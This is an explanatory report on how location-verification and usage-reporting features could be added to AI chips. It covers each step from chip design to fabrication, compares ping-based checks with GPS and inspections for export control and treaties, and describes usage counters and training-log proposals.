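# Where location-verification and usage-reporting features can be built into AI chips, from design to fabrication

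## How an AI chip is designed and made, and who controls each step

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Governments and researchers have proposed adding location verification and usage reporting to these chips. Location verification means checking a chip's location with evidence that its owner cannot easily falsify. Usage reporting means that a chip produces a signed record of how much computing it has done, or what kind. A verification feature is any circuit, key or piece of firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages a chip) that lets an outside party check a claim about a chip's location or usage.

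Who can add a location-verification or usage-reporting feature to a chip, and who else might be able to remove it, depends on how the chip is designed and made. *The EDA Primer*, an industry guide to chip-design software (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), divides the work into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. The stages overlap, and a problem in a late stage often sends engineers back to an early one. Until fabrication begins, the chip exists only as a series of documents and files, each made from the one before.

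### From specification to tested text

Planning comes first, before any circuits are designed. Managers set targets for performance, power, silicon area, cost and launch date. Architects turn the targets into block diagrams that show which units the chip will have, how much data must pass between them and how much area each may occupy.

Engineers then write the chip's digital logic as text in a hardware description language, nearly always SystemVerilog. They write at the register-transfer level (RTL), which means the text specifies which values move between registers (small on-chip memories) at each tick of the clock and what happens to them on the way. In the 1960s and 1970s, designers drew chips by hand, and technicians cut the shapes out of red film with knives. In 1981, according to Wong and colleagues, three new companies introduced workstations for schematic capture, which means drawing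 a circuit on a screen, component by component. In 1987, Synopsys released the first commercial program for logic synthesis, which generates gates from text, and text has since replaced drawn schematics for digital logic. An engineer who wanted to add a usage meter to a modern accelerator would therefore start by writing RTL.

RTL looks like software but describes hardware. In *Week 11 Part 1*, notes for a course on AI and chip design, Reddi and Tschand ask programmers to imagine every variable as a physical wire and every operation as a physical gate, all working at once. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip is custom work. The rest is reused from older designs or licensed from other companies as ready-made pieces called IP blocks. Memory controllers and cryptographic circuits are both available as IP blocks, so another company may well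 have designed the security part of a chip.

A small circuit makes the later steps easier to follow. Greaves, in *Synthesis Example*, a page of Cambridge teaching notes, uses a two-bit counter, which counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again. One line of RTL gives its behaviour:

`always @(posedge clk) if (cen) count<=count+1;`

At each rising edge of the clock, if the enable signal `cen` is on, the count goes up by one.

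The next step, functional verification, tests whether the design behaves as its specification requires. It is unrelated to verifying a chip's location. Engineers simulate the RTL and use a second body of code, the test bench, to feed it inputs. They or their software then compare the outputs with the expected ones. A test bench for a counter does little more than reset it and run the clock. An accelerator has far too many possible states to test them all, so engineers generate millions of random inputs within legal limits. They also use formal tools to prove that a chosen property holds for every possible input, for example that only privileged software can reach a certain register. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's effort. Even so, it has a limit that matters for security. Reddi and Tschand point out that engineers can prove particular properties but not that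 the whole chip is correct, and that they do not know every property they ought to prove.

When the tests have covered enough of the design and no serious bugs remain open, the company freezes the RTL. Any later change needs an engineering change order, a formal exception that requires new testing. Firmware teams start running their code months before the first chips are made. They load the RTL into emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design at about 50 MHz.

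### From text to shapes

Logic synthesis converts the RTL into a netlist, another text file, which lists gates and the connections between them. It also uses a file of constraints, such as speed, and a library of standard cells, which are small pre-designed circuits, mostly single gates, suited to the production process of a particular foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by other companies). In Greaves's example, the one line of RTL becomes six gates: an inverter, an XOR gate, two multiplexers and two flip-flops. Each flip-flop stores one bit of the count, and the inverter and XOR gate compute the next value.

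| Count now | Inverter output (next low bit) | XOR output (next high bit) | Count after the tick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 00 |

The multiplexers are switches that pass the new bits to the flip-flops when the enable signal is on. When it is off, they feed back the old bits, so the count does not change.

The same RTL can produce many different netlists. YosysHQ's *Mapping to cell libraries*, part of the manual for an open-source synthesis program, shows the program converting a similar counter first to generic gates and then to the cells of a sample library. That library has no XOR gate or multiplexer, so the program builds them from simpler gates.

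Synthesis can also add connections unrelated to the circuit's function. *How a chip is designed*, an introductory forum post, shows a netlist for an eight-bit counter in which the flip-flop for the lowest bit has two extra pins, a scan input and a scan enable. These pins allow test equipment at the factory to link flip-flops into a long chain, load test patterns and read the results. After each transformation of the design, a separate program runs an equivalence check, a mathematical proof that the old and new versions compute the same function.

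Engineers still use schematic capture, drawing the circuit component by component, for analogue and custom blocks where synthesis from RTL does not work, such as clock generators and the circuits that drive high-speed links to other chips. They simulate the circuit with the foundry's electrical models of its transistors, then draw the layout using templates that generate a transistor's shapes from its dimensions. The finished block goes into the main layout as a single piece.

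Placement and routing turns the netlist into geometry. The inputs are the netlist, the finished custom blocks, and files from the foundry's process design kit describing the size, pins and timing of every standard cell. Engineers make a floorplan that gives each large block its region. Software then places the standard cells in rows, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires. The counter becomes six small rectangles of equal height, probably close together because short wires are fast. Each rectangle contains shapes that the foundry or a library vendor drew in advance: strips of polysilicon that form the transistor gates, pieces of metal, and small squares where one layer connects to the next. The router connects the rectangles through the metal layers above them, and a high-performance AI processor can have 19 such layers. `count+1` is now a set of polygons,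 sorted by layer. The software also places spare cells across the chip so that engineers can repair a late bug by rewiring.

The last checks before manufacture are called sign-off. Engineers check the shapes in the layout against the foundry's design rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages, and confirm that every signal will arrive on time across a range of temperatures and voltages. In another check, called layout versus schematic, a program extracts a netlist from the finished shapes and compares it with the netlist used for placement. When everything passes, the company sends the layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The layout is exported as a file of several gigabytes in the GDSII format (from 1978) or its successor, OASIS.

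### From shapes to a working chip

Masks are made from that file. Each mask is a patterned plate that prints one layer of the layout on a wafer. Software first adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, so the pattern on the mask deliberately differs from the one the designers drew. Reddi and Tschand put the cost of a set of masks at an advanced node at $5–10 million, while Wong and colleagues put it in the tens of millions.

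The foundry then builds the chip in layers on silicon wafers. For each layer, it prints a pattern with light, deposits material and etches away the unwanted parts. The whole sequence takes thousands of steps. Wong and colleagues estimate that the first chips arrive 8–12 weeks after tape-out, while Reddi and Tschand allow three to six months for manufacturing as a whole. If the first chips have a fault, the designers correct the layout and order new masks. A small repair may need new masks only for the metal layers, but a large one usually needs a full new set.

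Testing happens both before and after packaging. Machines first test every chip on the finished wafers, using patterns that engineers computed during the design. Workers then cut out the good dies and mount them in packages. A large accelerator combines several dies with stacks of memory on a shared base. More tests follow, some at high temperature to weed out chips that would fail early. At this stage the maker also sets options permanently using fuses, which are bits that can be written only once. For example, it can disable faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower model. Fuses can also hold secret keys.

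Firmware is the last step, although its developers start work early. They compile source code into a binary file, which the vendor normally signs cryptographically. Firmware is easier to change after the sale than anything described so far. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the portion in read-only memory cannot be edited digitally.

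### Which company does what

Few companies that design leading chips also manufacture them, mainly because factories are so expensive. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of $15–20 billion for a leading-edge plant in 2020. Companies that design chips but outsource manufacturing are called fabless.

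Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that the company uses suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of Korea produce its wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply its memory. For packaging it uses CoWoS, a TSMC technology that mounts several dies side by side on a common layer. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Nvidia designs the products itself, but licenses some of the technology from third parties.

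In-house chips at cloud and AI companies often involve another party, a specialist hired to help turn the company's design into something a foundry can make. Google uses such specialists for its TPUs. In April 2026 Broadcom told US regulators that it had signed a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" future TPU generations. Liu (2026), in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*, names Broadcom and MediaTek as the current design suppliers and reports that Google is adding more. The partner in such an arrangement commonly does part or all of the physical design (the work from netlist to layout), but it is unclear from the phrase "develop and supply" where Google's work stops and Broadcom's begins.

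OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has similar origins. When OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled it in June 2026, OpenAI described the design as its own, made from scratch. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC manufactures the chip and Celestica, a Canadian firm, builds the servers. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom works quickly partly because it reuses its own logic across different customers' chips. A partner's standard block might therefore carry a verification feature, or a flaw in that feature, into several companies' accelerators at once.

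No single party sees every detail of how a chip is designed and made. The foundry receives the chip's layout as geometric shapes, but not the RTL code that describes its logic. The designer receives the foundry's process design kit, but Wong and colleagues write that even the foundry's closest customers never see its physical recipe. The designer still has the most influence over a verification feature, because it writes the specification and normally controls the firmware.

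### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

Nearly every proposal for a verification feature relies on three security functions. One is the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and that its other security checks depend on. If an attacker can read those keys or replace that part, the chip's signatures can't be trusted.

Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a chip run only firmware signed by an approved party, typically the hardware vendor. Baker and colleagues consider it a prerequisite for verification that relies on features built into the chip, because firmware constrains everything the chip does afterwards.

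Attestation is a signed statement by a chip of its identity and the firmware it is running. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the statement came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered it on the way. Attestation does not show whether the firmware measures location or use correctly.

Accelerators from several makers already contain versions of these functions, mainly to protect customers' data in the cloud. Their record is mixed. Baker and colleagues list secure boot failures at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, among others, and note that individual researchers on low budgets have more than once defeated leading companies' hardware security.

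### Export control and treaties

How much each stage of design and manufacturing matters depends on who distrusts whom. The prover is the party whose chips are checked, and the verifier is the party that checks them.

Export control is the simpler case. Since 2022 the US government has required licences for the sale of certain advanced Nvidia chips to China, and it wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere stay where they should. The verifier is the government, or a company acting for it, and the prover is whoever owns the chips. US legislation such as the Chip Security Act is based on this arrangement. The designer is subject to US law, so the verifier can largely trust the RTL, the layout and the designer's choice of foundry. The risk of tampering begins when the owner has the chip in its own building, with time and tools. Security then depends on how well the package resists opening,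 where the keys are stored and whether anyone but the vendor can replace the firmware.

Calling the designer "trusted" here means only that nobody expects it to sabotage its own feature. It may still build a weak one. Baker and colleagues describe constant pressure to put performance and early release ahead of security, and most hardware flaws cannot be fixed once the chip is made.

Verification is much harder under a treaty between rivals. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and each side's chips reported their own usage. American inspectors would be relying on RTL from a Chinese company, perhaps a Chinese foundry, and data centres controlled by the Chinese state. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem in reverse. The country being inspected might have weakened the feature at any stage from the specification onwards. That country would also worry that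 a monitoring device from the other side could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

Hardware security research often assumes that some parties in the process can be trusted and others cannot. Trippel and colleagues assume that trusted parties write, synthesise and lay out the design and test the finished chips, and that only the foundry might tamper with it. That assumption could fit an export-control regime that had doubts about its manufacturer, but it takes too much trust for granted to suit a treaty.

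Several proposals address using chips to verify treaties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add a separate "guarantee processor" to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. For all parties to trust it, the design would have to be fully open source, auditable and able to withstand tampering by states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how rivals could arrive at such a design by vetting an existing one, developing a new one together or using redundant designs, and how they could oversee production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that a fast processor that both sides trust may be difficult to design and has little precedent. A separate processor that only does the checking would not need to be fast.

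Export control and a treaty differ most sharply in the role of the vendor's signing key. Under export control, a location check is secure partly because only the vendor can approve new firmware. Under a treaty, the same key would allow one side's company to change what the chips report to the other side's inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and let a verifier chosen by the parties approve firmware instead.

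## What location verification and usage reporting need from a chip

Location verification and usage reporting both depend on a chip signing a message with a key that its owner cannot copy. In a location check, the chip signs a reply to a server, and the server measures how quickly the reply comes back. In a usage report, the chip signs a number, and the difficulty is ensuring that the owner cannot change the number before the chip signs it. Current accelerators contain most of what a location check needs, but a usage report that a suspicious verifier could rely on is further off.

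### Timing a signed reply

Network engineers measure the delay between two computers with a ping, a short message that the other machine sends straight back. Ping-based location verification adds a signature. The verifier sets up landmarks, which are trusted servers at known places, and a check then takes three steps:

1. A landmark generates a long random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
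2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes the time of arrival and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

Because the challenge is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance or reuse an old one. The signature ties the answer to one particular chip. The landmark times the answer with its own clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

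The main early study of the idea is Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in 2024. They also describe a version in which the chip starts the exchange by sending the current time, so the chip would need a clock that its owner could not adjust.

A signal has a top speed, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

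`distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2`

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends the challenge, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, and the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because a bad connection can also delay the reply from a nearby chip. This limitation is acceptable for export control, because the regulator mostly wants to know that a chip is *not* in a particular country. Brass and Aarne treat ruling out a country as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and they think a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

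If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip within 19 milliseconds, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, or on the mainland, which is further. Ruling out China is much harder from a landmark in Hanoi, which is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. The whole exchange would have to finish within about 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign its reply.

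### What signing time does to the bound

The landmark measures signing time and travel time together and cannot separate them, so at fibre speed each extra millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the bound. The table shows the effect for a chip that is actually 100 km from the landmark, on a perfectly direct cable.

| Time spent signing | Round-trip time | Distance the landmark can prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
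| 0 ms | 1 ms | within 100 km |
| 1 ms | 2 ms | within 200 km |
| 5 ms | 6 ms | within 600 km |
| 20 ms | 21 ms | within 2,100 km |

With 20 milliseconds of signing, the Singapore landmark could no longer rule out Hainan, even for a chip in the next room.

The verifier could subtract the signing time, but no more than the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds because the vendor's tests showed that signing takes that long, and an owner finds a way to sign in 3, the chip would appear up to 200 km nearer to the landmark than it is. A signing circuit with a short, constant delay is therefore more useful for a location check than one that is only fast on average.

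The distance-bounding protocols that Brands and Chaum introduced in 1993 avoid this problem. The two devices first exchange single bits as fast as they can, and the landmark times only that exchange. The slow signature comes afterwards and covers the bits already sent. The bit exchange has to run in dedicated logic for its timing to be useful, so a designer would have to plan for it in the RTL.

### Detours, shortcuts and stolen keys

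Internet traffic is slower than the formula assumes, because cables take detours and messages queue at routers. A verifier can get a tighter estimate by converting delay into distance at the speed typical of traffic in the region. However, Brass and Aarne warn that an owner with access to dark fibre (cable that carries no other traffic) could return replies faster than typical traffic allows, making the chip seem closer than it is. If ordinary traffic in a region averages 100 km per millisecond, a verifier that measures a 10-millisecond round trip would estimate that the chip is 500 km away, but over a direct private line it could be 1,000 km away.

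The strict bound does not have this weakness, since it already assumes a direct cable. But radio signals travel faster than signals in a cable, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wanted to allow for them would have to widen the bound in the example from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

Adding landmarks narrows the area. Each reply places the chip inside a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. If two landmarks 1,600 km apart each place the chip within 1,000 km, the overlap is a lens 400 km wide and 1,200 km long. With more landmarks, software can search for the position that best fits all the delays. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites Kohls and Diaz (2022), who did this with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, and got a median error under 100 km. The 2025 paper also suggests that satellite links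 could help where accuracy matters most, such as near a border with a country under export controls. The owner would probably have to install antennas, and whoever ran the scheme would have to pay for satellite time.

A chip's owner can always delay its replies. Under the strict bound, this only makes the chip harder to locate, and a chip that nobody can locate is a reason to investigate. Delays do more harm to a best-fit estimate, because a few false ones can shift it toward the wrong location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also list compromised landmarks as a risk, because someone who controls a landmark can report false times.

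The most serious failure occurs when an owner extracts a chip's private key, because another device near the landmark can then answer in the chip's place and pass every step of the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of relying on a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. That is promising, but a regulator would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, even as they age.

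### Why GPS is weaker evidence

According to Brass and Aarne, GPS is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, compared with about 10 to 1,000 km for methods based on network delay. They still advise against relying on GPS alone.

A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, and the chip passes the result to the verifier. If the owner feeds the receiver false signals, the chip will put a valid signature on a false position. Brass and Aarne say the equipment for this can cost as little as $200. With a ping, the landmark makes the measurement instead, and the owner would have to send a signal faster than light to make the chip appear closer than the strict bound allows.

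GPS also needs a view of the sky, which a server rack in a data centre does not have. Brass and Aarne find similar weaknesses in what they call topology-based methods, which work out a position from nearby mobile masts, wifi routers or internet addresses. These methods are accurate to about 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but they depend on insecure public infrastructure and typically need an antenna. Brass and Aarne think GPS and topology-based methods are probably good enough for an owner who is very worried about being caught, such as a closely regulated multinational, but not for a smuggler.

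### How pings compare with inspections

Regulators could also send people to inspect the chips. In October 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen that compares the options. Feldgoise explained the results to CSET's Emily Tavenner in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*

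The study counts a method as effective if it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which it split into GPS-based, topology-based and ping-based methods. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

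The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. It considers physical inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

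That result is strong evidence about relative cost, but much weaker evidence about how many smuggled chips either method would catch, because nobody knows how many have been smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise stresses that all such figures extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found. He expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says the amount of smuggling that the extra cost would deter is "unknowable".

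Feldgoise also says that ping-based verification has serious limitations. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET says the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. By the formula above, a bound of 32 km requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check.

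Avellar and Grunewald reach similar conclusions about pings but rate one alternative more favorably. They consider ping-based checks, on-site inspections and random return requests highly effective. In a return request, BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a US embassy or similar office. This closely resembles the mail-in inspection that CSET rejected on security grounds. The disagreement is probably about how easily an owner could send in a different chip with the right label. Avellar and Grunewald mention that risk and would train staff to spot substitutions.

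Physical inspection can fail as well. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result by having a powered-on chip sign an attestation. The signing key that makes a ping trustworthy would therefore also help on-site inspectors.

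Pings can't locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because it has no power or network connection and can't answer a challenge. Inspections and shipping records can partly fill this gap. With pings alone, a verifier would detect diversion on the way to the customer only later, when the chip failed to report from its expected location. To notice a missing report, the verifier needs a registry of which chips exist and where each belongs. Brass and Aarne recommend such a registry, as do Avellar and Grunewald. A regulator could also use it to look for a sudden change in a chip's usual response delay, which might mean that someone has moved the chip or might just be the result of a new cable.

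### What a location check would cost

In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They thought chips would probably need no new hardware. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald gave a higher estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They attribute these figures to Brass and Aarne, but the summary of the 2024 report gives only the lower total. Even the higher estimate is small compared with a large chipmaker's profits.

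Estimates of the time needed also vary. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. The shorter estimate looks reasonable for a basic version. Researchers have already built a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has monitoring software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require many cloud providers outside the United States to use this software. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips would take longer, because it would depend on how well the hardware protects the key.

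### The counters already on the chip

A location check verifies where a chip is. A usage report would show how much work the chip has done, and the obvious starting point is the circuits that accelerators already contain.

Modern processors have hardware performance counters, registers that go up by one whenever a particular event happens. They work much like the two-bit counter in the previous section but are wider. At nearly two billion clock ticks a second, a 32-bit counter of ticks returns to zero after little more than two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last about 300 years.

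On a data-centre GPU, the counters cover such things as:

- clock cycles, and how many of them each core spent working
- instructions, sorted by type
- cycles in which the matrix units were busy (these circuits do most of the arithmetic in AI)
- bytes read from and written to memory
- bytes sent over the links to other chips.

Engineers put counters on the chip to debug and tune programs. If a training program runs at half the expected speed, they can show whether the matrix units are waiting for memory or for data from another chip. Nvidia supplies profiling tools that read the counters, and data-centre operators use some of the same figures to see which machines are idle.

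An engineer who uses a chip's counters for debugging needs no protection against dishonest readings, since she would only mislead herself. A verifier does need that protection, because software on the owner's server chooses which events to count, can reset the totals and reads the results. A chip also has fewer physical counters than kinds of event, so a profiler may run the same code several times to collect all the figures. These features are harmless in debugging, but each would give the owner a chance to change the figures in a usage report.

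A usable report would need a counter that only goes up and the owner's software cannot reset or pause. The chip would have to store the total where it survives a power loss, or the owner could erase a month's record by switching the machine off. At the end of each period, firmware would collect the total, the chip's identity, the dates, its own version number and a fresh challenge from the verifier, and the chip would sign them together. The challenge shows that the report is new. As with any attestation, somebody still has to check that the firmware version named in the report counts correctly.

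Speed hardly matters for usage reporting. A chip could take a second to sign a monthly report without causing any problem, although the same delay would ruin a ping used to verify location. The report could even be carried out of the building on a memory stick.

The designers would also have to decide what to count. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a single total that mixed the two would mean little. Counting busy cycles is simpler, but the amount of useful work in a busy cycle varies. The choice also affects privacy. In 2019 Nvidia restricted access to its counters to administrators by default, after researchers showed that one user could use them to learn about another user's program. A detailed usage report could leak the same kind of information to a verifier.

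### Why a count does not reveal its purpose

Even with a perfect count of a chip's multiplications, a verifier could not tell from the count alone whether the chip was training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather, because all three consist largely of multiplying and adding numbers.

A standard rule of thumb makes the problem concrete. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

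`training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations`

`serving: 2 × 70 billion × 4.2 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations`

A company that trained Chinchilla and a company that used it to process 4.2 trillion tokens for customers would report the same total computation. Other counters, such as one for traffic on the links between chips, could help distinguish the two, because chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data at every step. But a developer could disguise a training run by accepting some loss of speed to change the traffic pattern, and a large model also needs several chips to exchange data when it is only answering questions.

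*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this whole area as unsolved. Its questions include whether trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into) can reliably attest to the data a chip is processing, and how to verify the use of computing power without such environments.

### Shavit's training logs

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a three-part method for determining what a chip was used for. The chip would keep traces of its work that an inspector could later compare with the developer's declarations, so it would not need to classify the work itself.

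The first is on the chip. From time to time, firmware takes a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters) in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from data so that any change to the data gives a different string. It takes up little room, and nobody can work out the weights from it, so the model stays secret.

The second part is the developer's job. For each training run, the developer records the data and settings and saves copies of the model at different points in training. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the record of the run that the snapshot came from. The inspector checks that the weights match the hash, then repeats a few stretches of the training, starting from one saved copy and seeing whether the declared data and settings lead to the next. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole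 run. The results won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so the check has to tolerate small differences without accepting a forged record. Shavit treats this as an unsolved research problem. The check also exposes the developer's data to whoever repeats the training, so it would have to happen on computers that both sides trust.

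The third part is control of the supply chain. Inspectors need to know who holds the chips, because a developer with thousands of unregistered chips could train on those and show inspectors only the registered ones. Brass and Aarne cite the same paper as a source for their chip registry.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an undeclared run used a fraction *f* of a developer's chips and left a snapshot on each, and inspectors picked *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

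`1 − (1 − f)^n`

If 1% of the chips were used in a training run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% were used, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. Sampling therefore works best on large training runs, which use many chips and are the runs governments worry about most.

The proposal requires much more of a chip than a counter does. The firmware has to identify which part of memory holds the weights. In a large run each chip holds only a fragment of the model, so the developer must also show how the fragments fit together. The proposal also depends on the firmware being the approved version, since a modified one could store the hash of a harmless model instead.

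### Adding up thousands of reports

Large models are trained on many chips at once. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible average for an H100 in training, one chip would need almost 8,000 years to do that much work, while a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days. To check a training run against a threshold like this, a verifier has to add up the usage reports from all the chips involved, so it has to know which reports belong to the run.

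Missing reports are the first difficulty. If 1% of the chips in that cluster sent no reports for a year, those 1,000 chips could carry out about 1.3 × 10^25 unreported operations, enough to train Chinchilla about twenty times. Some chips will stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as hardware failure. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% a year had to be physically replaced because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year, and the verifier would have to establish that each one was really broken, probably by inspecting it.

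Even complete reports would not show which chips worked together. A developer could split one run between several data centres, or between companies that look unrelated, so that each stayed below the limit. A cloud provider's total might also pass the limit even if no single customer came near it. Location checks help a little. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could use them to spot large clusters of active chips in one region, which might indicate training. But if the checks are accurate to 32 km at best, two unrelated data centres in the same business park would look like one cluster. Counters on the links between chips would be better evidence if each report identified the chips at the other end. Such reports would also give the verifier a map of the developer's network, which many developers would regard as a trade secret.

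*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* raises two related questions that designers of such a system would have to answer: how to make verification efficient enough to run across large clusters, and how to keep it from enabling unnecessarily broad surveillance. Signing a monthly total takes almost no computation. Snapshots and repeated training take more, but unlike the total, they provide evidence of what the chips were used for.

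A separate guarantee processor could in principle handle both features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to a chip that already had such a processor would take less than a year. The paper also notes that a strong enough guarantee processor would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

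### The parts and when they are fixed

The table below lists what each feature needs. An embedded security block can supply several of these parts, and some of the others are outside the chip.

| Part | Location verification | Usage reporting | Stage that fixes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key | Signs the challenge | Signs the report | RTL and layout set where the chip keeps the key; the maker usually writes its value during testing |
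| Random numbers | The landmark generates the challenge; the chip may need random numbers to sign | Same, with the challenge showing that the report is new | RTL, plus schematic capture for any analogue noise source |
| Timer | In the landmark, unless the chip has to state the time | On the chip or with the verifier, to mark the reporting period | RTL, plus schematic capture for the clock generator |
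| Counter | Not needed | Counts operations or busy cycles; must resist resetting | RTL; firmware can choose only among events that the designers wired up |
| Signing logic | Should have a short, constant delay | Speed hardly matters | RTL for a dedicated circuit; firmware if a small processor on the chip does the signing |
| Protected storage | Holds the key | Holds the key, running totals and any snapshot hashes | RTL and layout for storage on the chip; board design for a separate memory chip |
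| Firmware | Receives challenges and sends replies | Reads counters, saves totals and assembles reports | The vendor can update most of it after sale; masks fix any part in read-only memory |
| Network path | Needs a short, direct route to a landmark | Any route will do, even a slow one | RTL for the chip's own interface; the owner chooses the route when installing the chip, and the verifier can add landmarks later |

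## Specification and logic design: where a feature becomes part of the chip

Engineers write most of a verification feature in RTL, implementing only what the specification includes. Architects therefore settle some of the most important questions before anyone designs a circuit: what a usage counter can observe, which processor signs the reports, how much of the feature the owner's software can access, and whether anyone can switch it off.

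### Choices in the specification

A counter can only count events that are wired to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists five quantities worth measuring: arithmetic operations, total instructions, use of the matrix units, traffic to and from memory, and traffic leaving the chip. If the architects leave one out, firmware may have no way to measure it later. Which quantities to measure depends on the rule the chip is meant to support. For example, a limit on how fast chips may exchange data requires a meter on the links between them, and a count of arithmetic operations would not help. Performance counters already count many of these events, so much of the wiring exists.

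Flash memory can preserve a meter's total through a power cut, but it is slow and wears out, so the chip can't write to it after every operation. The paper suggests copying the total to flash about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, a chip doing 4 × 10^14 operations per second could lose up to an hour's count, or about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. For rare events, such as licence activations, the chip could permanently record each one by burning a fuse.

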